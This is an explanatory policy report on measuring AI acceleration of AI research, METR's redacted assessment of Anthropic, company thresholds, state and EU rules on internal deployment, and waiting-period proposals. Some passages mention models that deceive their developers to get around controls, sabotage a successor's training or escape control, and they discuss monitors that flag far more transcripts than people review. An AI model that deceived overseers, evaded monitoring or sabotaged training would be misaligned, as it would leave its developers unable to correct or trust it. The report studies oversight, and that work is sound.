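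Even if a survey is accurate, people could disagree about how individual productivity affects a lab's progress. Anthropic said in the spring that doubling its overall progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Its staff had reported a fourfold gain, so that would mean about fortyfold. Redwood Research guessed that a fivefold gain would be enough. The same survey could therefore mean that Anthropic was far from doubling its progress or close to it.

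Work logs don't rely on people's memories but share some of the same problems. METR (2026) used logs to estimate that seven of its technical staff saved time by a factor of about 1.5 to 13 on tasks they did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR treated these estimates as a soft upper bound, because people don't use the agent for all their work and may not have done some of those tasks without it.

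METR recommends that labs ask about value, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. That should give better estimates, but the lab would still choose the questions and decide which answers to publish.

### What Anthropic showed METR and what it redacted

METR's access to Anthropic improved during 2026. The table compares the terms of three pieces of work, including *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

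| METR's work | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do before publication | What it redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the February risk report, May | Supplementary documents and correspondence | Veto or redact | Nothing |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Veto or redact | Nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Internal data, the private risk report and about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

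The assessment with the best access was by far the most heavily redacted. A review may therefore have no redactions simply because the evaluator saw little sensitive information.

The internal data for the November assessment included benchmark scores, training figures and the date each model became available to most employees. These dates let METR place models that were never released on the same timeline as public ones. Anthropic could decline individual requests, according to Brinsa, though METR never asked to try the unreleased models itself.

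METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It used that right to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable because the figures that let METR rule out training compute as the cause of the speed-up would also interest competitors. But readers can't check whether each redaction was necessary, and METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

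METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. This makes relying on one evaluator more of a problem, because ambiguous evidence benefits most from many independent readers, and very few people have seen this evidence.

Cotra (2026) describes a related problem with outside audits in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules, but no such rules exist for the risk of losing control of AI, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could prove or disprove. Evaluators currently have to develop the method as well as check the result, so outsiders need to see enough of the evidence to criticise both.

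The assessment was also supposed to cover how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this was dropped from its scope midway. The assessment can therefore show that capabilities are improving faster, but not whether safety research has the resources to keep up.

METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but they give it free access and tokens, and it needs their permission to evaluate them again. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. An evaluator that can lose its access isn't fully independent, even if it never softens a conclusion.

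That announcement, on 15 October, also introduced better terms. According to the Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, six METR staff would get company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis. This should let evaluators check more for themselves. Readers gain less, because Anthropic still intends to keep some information about computing power and training private. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain the full November report, which would let more people read it without giving the details to competitors.

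### What companies could measure and disclose

Better routine disclosure would make outsiders less dependent on special assessments. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures and discuss how easy each would be to collect, how it could mislead and how sensitive it is. One is compute efficiency, or how much less computing power a lab needs each year to reach a given score. Suppose the computing power needed used to fall to a third each year and now falls to a ninth. The lab is making two threefold improvements a year instead of one, so its methods are improving twice as fast.

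This would be more informative than a staff survey, but it wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from AI. A lab could also lower the figure by training models for the chosen benchmark. The most likely failure is that companies would refuse to publish the figure, since Anthropic cites compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive information.

For some other sensitive measures, such as how companies divide their computing power between activities, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. Totals protect secrets but can hide a large change at the company that matters most. If five labs each used the same amount of computing power for agents, and one doubled its use while the others stayed the same, the total would rise by only 20%.

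*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* groups possible disclosures into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weighs the benefits and risks of each. Under usage, a company might report how many hours its agents spend on AI research, but this figure could stay the same while the agents did much more work. For example, if Claude sessions at Anthropic spent 60% of their time waiting for people instead of 80%, the agents would do twice as much work in the same reported hours.

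Pistillo and colleagues argue that measures of how much work AI does are already becoming less useful. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges, so that share can hardly rise even if AI takes over much more of the research. They propose measuring which decisions companies delegate to AI. A company would rate AI's autonomy for each type of task, identify lines of research in which AI leads every task, and report how much computing power agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion.

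If a lab ran the same 10,000 agents all year but started letting them choose their own experiments, the last figure would change while the count of agents would not. The measure fails if human approval becomes a formality. If a researcher has to approve every experiment but accepts almost all of them within seconds, the company can truthfully report that agents allocate nothing.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals from agents and counting how often people reject them. They acknowledge that reviewers may behave differently when they suspect a test. Major decisions are also rare, so the sample would be small. If reviewers rejected 18 of 20 flawed proposals (90%), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 99%.

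### A study that could settle the dispute

These disclosures would help track how labs use AI, but they wouldn't show whether a model does better research in a lab than in a sandbox. Testing the same model in both settings could show this, and adding the lab's advantages to the sandbox one at a time would show which of them matter.

The study could work like this:

1. Researchers choose 40 recent jobs from a lab that the model could not have seen in training. These range from writing a kernel to answering an open research question, and some would take a person several days. Each job has a self-contained version with the same goal and standard of success.
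2. A fresh copy of the model attempts each job three times in a standard sandbox. The researchers then add a lab-sized budget, the private code and documents, the internal tools and finally staff help, repeating the attempts at each step.
3. They also remove each advantage in turn from the complete set. Private code may be useful only with the tool that searches it, and a helpful colleague may make the documents unnecessary. Together with the previous step, this makes eight conditions.
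4. Staff follow written rules about what help they can give, and record how long it takes. Other staff do the same jobs without AI.
5. Graders score the results without knowing which condition produced them. An editor first puts every result into a standard format and removes references to internal tools. Afterwards, the graders guess the condition, which shows whether the disguise worked.

Some staff may refuse to work without AI, as happened in METR's second productivity experiment. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. A lab could ask each person to give up AI for only a few days.

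The main possible results would have quite different consequences:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| No lab condition improves the results | The case for the lab baseline fails for these tasks |
| Only the larger budget helps | Outside testers could close the gap by spending more |
| Private code or internal tools help | Tests outside the lab would miss real capability |
| Private code makes results worse | Sandboxes could cause false alarms |
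| Only staff help improves the results | Sandboxes would understate the lab's output but not the model's autonomy |
| The full lab set-up adds about the same on every kind of task | Standard tests with a safety margin would be enough |
| The gain varies greatly between kinds of task | Someone would have to test each kind inside the lab |

If staff help raised the success rate, the recorded hours would show whether it also saved time. The study couldn't settle the argument about bottlenecks, which concerns the pace of the whole lab.

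Forty jobs with three attempts each would give 120 results per condition. If success rates were near 50% and the results were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions would be about 13 percentage points. The study would detect a true 15-point effect more often than not, but would usually miss a 5-point one. With only ten jobs of each kind, the margin of error for a single kind would be about 25 points. The study would therefore need more jobs to determine whether one safety margin could cover every kind of work, unless the differences were very large.

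The cost depends mainly on the budget per attempt. Suppose each attempt costs $1,000 in the sandbox and, with a lab-sized budget, $10,000 including chips, which was METR's limit for its NanoGPT runs. Six of the eight conditions have the larger budget, so computing would cost about $7.4 million. Preparing the jobs, helping the model, grading and doing the jobs without AI might take 5,600 hours of skilled work. At $200 an hour, that would add about $1.1 million, for a total of about $8.5 million. A lab might mind losing its researchers' time more than spending the money.

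A first stage could compare only the plain sandbox with the full lab set-up, which would cost about $1.8 million on the same assumptions. If the difference were close to zero, a government might decide that standard tests were good enough for these tasks. That result wouldn't show that the individual advantages were useless, since staff help could be making up for confusing code. But the combined effect is enough for a tester who only wants to know whether a sandbox underestimates the model.

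A lab could run the study soonest because it already has the models, code and staff. But if it worked alone, readers would have the same reasons to doubt the results as they do with Anthropic's survey. An outside evaluator with access similar to an employee's would be a better choice. So would a government institute, if it could use the unreleased models and choose the jobs itself. If several labs followed the same procedure, readers could also see whether one company's result applies to the others.

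Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence would apply much less here, because the study could publish success rates for each condition without revealing the code, the tools or how the company trains its models. Competitors might still learn that a certain kind of tool was worth building, so a lab might ask to combine the results for code and tools. It should have to ask before the first attempt, because a lab that had already seen the results might withhold only the ones it disliked.

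## What company thresholds and laws take as the baseline

Companies and lawmakers have had to choose reference conditions without a study of that kind. Company policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. The thresholds for AI research mostly describe a model's effect on the company's own work. The laws largely leave companies to set their own thresholds, although some require them to manage the risks of internal use.

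### How three companies define dangerous research ability

Twelve companies had published safety policies for their most capable models by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, gives two ways to reach its threshold for AI research. The first is that models become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is "dramatic acceleration", meaning that Anthropic sees AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate or expects them to.

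The normal rate here is the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, or the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without such help, whichever is higher. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a lab that normally triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double that rate, the lab would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain.

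In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches "High", the lower of two levels, if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it delivers a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

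The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise has one threshold for acceleration and another for automation. The first requires AI progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates", as quoted in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*.

| Company | Help to staff or replacement of staff | Acceleration | Evidence the company has used |
|---|---|---|---|
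| Anthropic (July 2026) | Replaces the entire research staff | Twice the normal rate | Staff surveys, benchmark trends, internal data |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: a mid-career assistant for everyone. Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Critical: five times the 2024 rate | Coding and research tests, some built from its own work |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Replaces any team of Google's AI researchers at similar cost | "Substantially" faster than before | Research engineering tests, including RE-Bench |

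None of the three companies states its threshold as a test score, so as written, all three thresholds use something close to the lab baseline. But much of the companies' evidence has come from sandboxes. OpenAI's 2025 tests of GPT-5 included reproducing its engineers' code changes and solving problems that had delayed its own projects. These tests bring some private code into the sandbox, but not OpenAI's staff or computing budget. Google DeepMind ran Gemini models on RE-Bench, which tests whether a model can do research engineering but doesn't measure whether Google's progress has sped up. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

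The same rate of progress could also have different consequences at different companies. At METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic is close to its own acceleration threshold. A company with OpenAI's threshold would have to speed up by a further factor of 2.6 to reach it. Google DeepMind's wording is "substantially", with no number attached, so nobody can tell how close a company at this rate would be to its threshold.

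Measuring acceleration directly avoids having to estimate lab performance from a sandbox score, but it takes months of data. OpenAI calls its fivefold measure a lagging indicator for this reason. Anthropic can act earlier because its policy also counts expected acceleration, but the result then depends more on the company's judgement.

### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in early November 2026, Anthropic said in the amended prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. On 6 November, the day after METR's estimate came out, Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. METR had credited AI with most of the current speed-up, and the policy only requires AI's role to be plausible.

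On 9 November, Anthropic said in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

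Cotra and Anthropic now agree that the company has met the threshold, but for different reasons. She thinks progress that has already happened is enough, while Anthropic relies partly on a forecast. Zinner is right that Anthropic's two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where its research is going. But the threshold is awkward to apply to a single model, because it concerns acceleration across the whole company over many months, and a newly released model hasn't had time to double annual progress.

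The benchmark scores can't settle the disagreement, because the difference between METR's 1.9 and a strict doubling is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. The choice of comparison period could matter more. METR compared the recent pace with an earlier average, but Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. If the best three generations had improved a hypothetical 20% faster than that average, the recent pace would be only about 1.6 times the fastest rate, well short of the threshold.

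Crossing the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. The company plans ambitious security research, complete logs of its critical AI development work, systematic checks of its models' behavior, and outside review of its risk reports. It also recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry, including enough security to keep well-resourced states from stealing a model and controls that even a chief executive couldn't evade. But it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", arguing that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

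Crossing a threshold does not always mean there is an emergency. Anthropic's July models may already have crossed this threshold, and METR agreed with Anthropic that they carried a low risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic can also change the threshold. An earlier version of its policy set a lower one, which was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The current version mentions only automating the work of the whole research staff, though it says earlier thresholds may be sensible. In April 2026, Anthropic reworded the definition of doubled progress and described the edit as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance. Even so, a company that is about to cross a threshold shouldn't be the only one deciding where to set it.

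### Which legal duties begin before release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest rules to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Several duties begin before a model's release. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of their models. The framework must also describe how they review their risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company.

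Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment it has made of the risk from internal use. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, including some cases in which a model deceives the company to get around its controls. The company must publish a report on any model it releases, but not on models it uses only internally.

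New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that its treatment of internal use is very similar to that of California's law, with the same quarterly summaries. But the Act gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and requires them to register. It also lacks California's protections for whistleblowers, who may be the only way for outsiders to learn about an internal model.

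Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and resembles the other two. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If auditors have to check how a company manages internal use, the audit would be valuable even in a year when the company releases nothing.

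Neither the California nor the New York law defines "extensively". Suppose a company gives a new model to 30 of its 3,000 employees, and those 30 run thousands of agents that do most of the company's experiments. Only 1% of employees use the model, but it may use more computing power than any other model the company has. The laws also don't specify which changes to a model require a new disclosure between reporting dates, although internal models can change every week. Officials receive summaries without the underlying test results, and neither law provides for anyone independent to verify the summaries.

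Incident reporting depends on the company noticing the incident. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that people review about 50 of them. The monitors may filter out harmless transcripts very well, but if the company misses an incident, a reporting deadline that runs from discovery never starts.

A deeper gap is that California's duties address catastrophic risk and don't cover the acceleration of AI research. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack with little human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Doubling a lab's rate of progress would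 not by itself meet this definition.

A company's own threshold could fill the gap if it were part of the framework that the law requires the company to follow. But Anthropic says it handles requirements such as SB 53's in separate compliance frameworks, so crossing the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't automatically have legal consequences.

### Does the EU's AI Act reach internal deployment?

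The AI Act applies to providers that put AI systems on the market or into service, and its definition of putting into service includes supplying a system for the provider's own use. A lab that gives its staff a new system has arguably put it into service. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* examines two other ways the Act could apply to internal use. Employees in the EU might make the company a "deployer" there, and the Act also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that general-purpose models come under the Act when a company integrates them into AI systems, so the model inside an internal system could be covered too.

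Labs can rely on two main exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company has developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. A lab could argue that using a model to improve AI is this kind of work.

The reply to the first exemption is that it covers only models that exist solely for research, which excludes a general-purpose model that also fixes the company's products or answers questions from its legal department. The second exemption ends once a system is in service, so a lab can rely on it only if internal use doesn't count as service, which is the point in dispute.

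Two other details of the Act favor the labs. Its definition of "putting into service" refers to own use in the EU, so use confined to California may fall outside it. According to an explanatory passage, a provider's own model should not count as placed on the market if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

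Much could depend on what "essential" means. If a model helps build its successor and the company sells only the successor, a regulator could call the first model essential to that product. The company could reply that its researchers would have built the successor anyway, a few months later. Stronger evidence that AI is speeding up the lab's research would weaken this reply.

The argument that the EU AI Act covers an internal model is strongest when staff in the EU use a general-purpose model for many kinds of work, and weakest when a team in California uses one only for experiments. Even if the Act applies, a company that has signed the Code of Practice may have lighter obligations for an internal model than for a released one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* explains that the company must provide detailed reports on a model when it places the model on the market. For internal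 systems, the main document is the company's general safety framework. The company must report serious incidents throughout a model's life and reassess the model after a material change in capability, but the company decides which changes are material.

### Four months of internal use and no sale

Suppose a large AI company in San Francisco finishes training a frontier model in January 2027. From 1 February to 31 May, its researchers, including a few in Paris, use the model extensively to write code and design experiments for its successor. The company then retires the model without ever selling it or letting anyone outside use it.

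| Regime | What applies during the four months | What never begins |
|---|---|---|
| California | A published framework that covers internal use, one or two risk summaries to the state, and incident reports within 15 days | The public report on the model |
| New York | Registration of the company, a framework, one or two risk summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours | Disclosures tied to release |
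| Illinois | Probably framework and incident duties like those of the other two states | The independent audit, which starts in 2028 |
| EU, if internal use counts | Duties to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | The detailed report, unless internal use also counts as placing the model on the market |
| EU, if it doesn't count | Nothing for this model | All duties specific to the model |

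Using the model in Paris makes the first reading of the EU's rules more plausible. The company would have a better chance of avoiding those rules if it kept the model in California.

The public might never learn that this model existed, because the published frameworks describe general procedures and the summaries go to officials. None of the state duties in the table would specifically require the company to disclose how much sooner the successor arrived because of the model. Some companies voluntarily disclose more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the unreleased Model 2 as well as Mythos 5, and describes a review before internal deployment.

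The state laws also don't require a waiting period. Once the company has followed its own framework, it can immediately start using the model to help build the next one.

### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed changing this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with employee-like access, a limit on the speed of AI self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it and again when they start using it internally. The government could block either step if the risk to the public were unacceptable.

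The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei thinks a ban on all use of AI to improve AI would make little sense, because labs have done this for years, often in mundane ways such as writing code to filter data. But he thinks it would be dangerous for models to build their successors one after another without human intervention or understanding. The delay would give people some time to examine each model before it is used to improve the next one.

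In the example, a 60-day wait would leave the company 60 days to use the model for AI research before retiring it, and a 90-day wait would leave 30. The rule wouldn't require estimating how good the model is at research, which makes it attractive when testers can't agree on a baseline. But someone would still have to decide whether a model is "significantly" more capable than the last, and a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

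Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, and Amodei says it may lengthen the wait over time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the gap between 14 days and his recommendation to pressure on labs to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to at least January.

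The main objection is that the wait is too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the idea but estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and that Anthropic's 14 days would delay it by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay a later milestone, AI far beyond human ability in general, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Both analyses use a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published Lifland's post, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

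The delay is modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster than its predecessor. During a 60-day wait, the lab does with the old model what would have taken 50 days with the new one, so it loses ten days. Larger delays build up over several generations because the lab waits again for each new model, and each late model delays the next.

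In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that pacing could provide an extra year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would take a wait of about six months, based on Gould and Bostock's figures. The wait would probably have to be longer, since each day of waiting adds less delay in their 60-day case than in their 14-day case.

Lifland also thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so he wants a pause in AI research while the two countries negotiate. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

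Even a short delay could be worthwhile if companies use the time to improve security, though it could be nearly worthless if they only wait. In Lifland's model, postponing the initial training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei says the postponement helped Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

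### Patel's amendment

Two days after Amodei's essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed that the public should have the model during the wait. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) suggests that a company should not be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the model has been publicly available for at least 90 days. This rule would have barred the company in the example from using its unreleased model to build a successor.

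Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen without such a rule. Releasing a model takes safeguards, legal work, user interfaces and extra training for things like slide design, none of which helps a lab build the next model. The leading lab may also decide that reaching far more powerful AI first matters more than current sales. Even if the gap stayed at six weeks, the difference in capability would grow as progress sped up. Anthropic's index rose about 1.7 points in six weeks at the old rate and rises about 3.3 at the recent one.

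He thinks public use would help companies find and fix problems in their models' behavior, alert governments and voters to what AI can do, and keep one company from gathering too much power. It would also give outside testers three months with a model before that model could help build its successor.

To the objection that some models are too dangerous to release, Patel replies that a company that can't trust a model with the public certainly shouldn't trust it to build a more powerful one. He compares using such a model internally to leaving a pit bull at home with a baby because the dog is too dangerous for the park. In his view, the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor.

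This is convincing if the danger is that the model itself has bad goals, because a model inside a lab could sabotage its successor's training, but it is less convincing for misuse. A model with no bad goals might give a stranger useful help with a biological weapon, while a few hundred vetted and monitored employees could use it safely. Patel would let companies take time to build safeguards before release, but if they couldn't make the safeguards strong enough, his rule would also stop them from using the model for AI research. He sees that as an advantage because he considers AI that improves itself the most dangerous use.

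He suggests that public models might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors can't use them to build their own successors during the wait. A standard test of the public version would then measure the refusals and show little about the model's research ability. Evaluators would need a version without that restriction, which only the company could give them.
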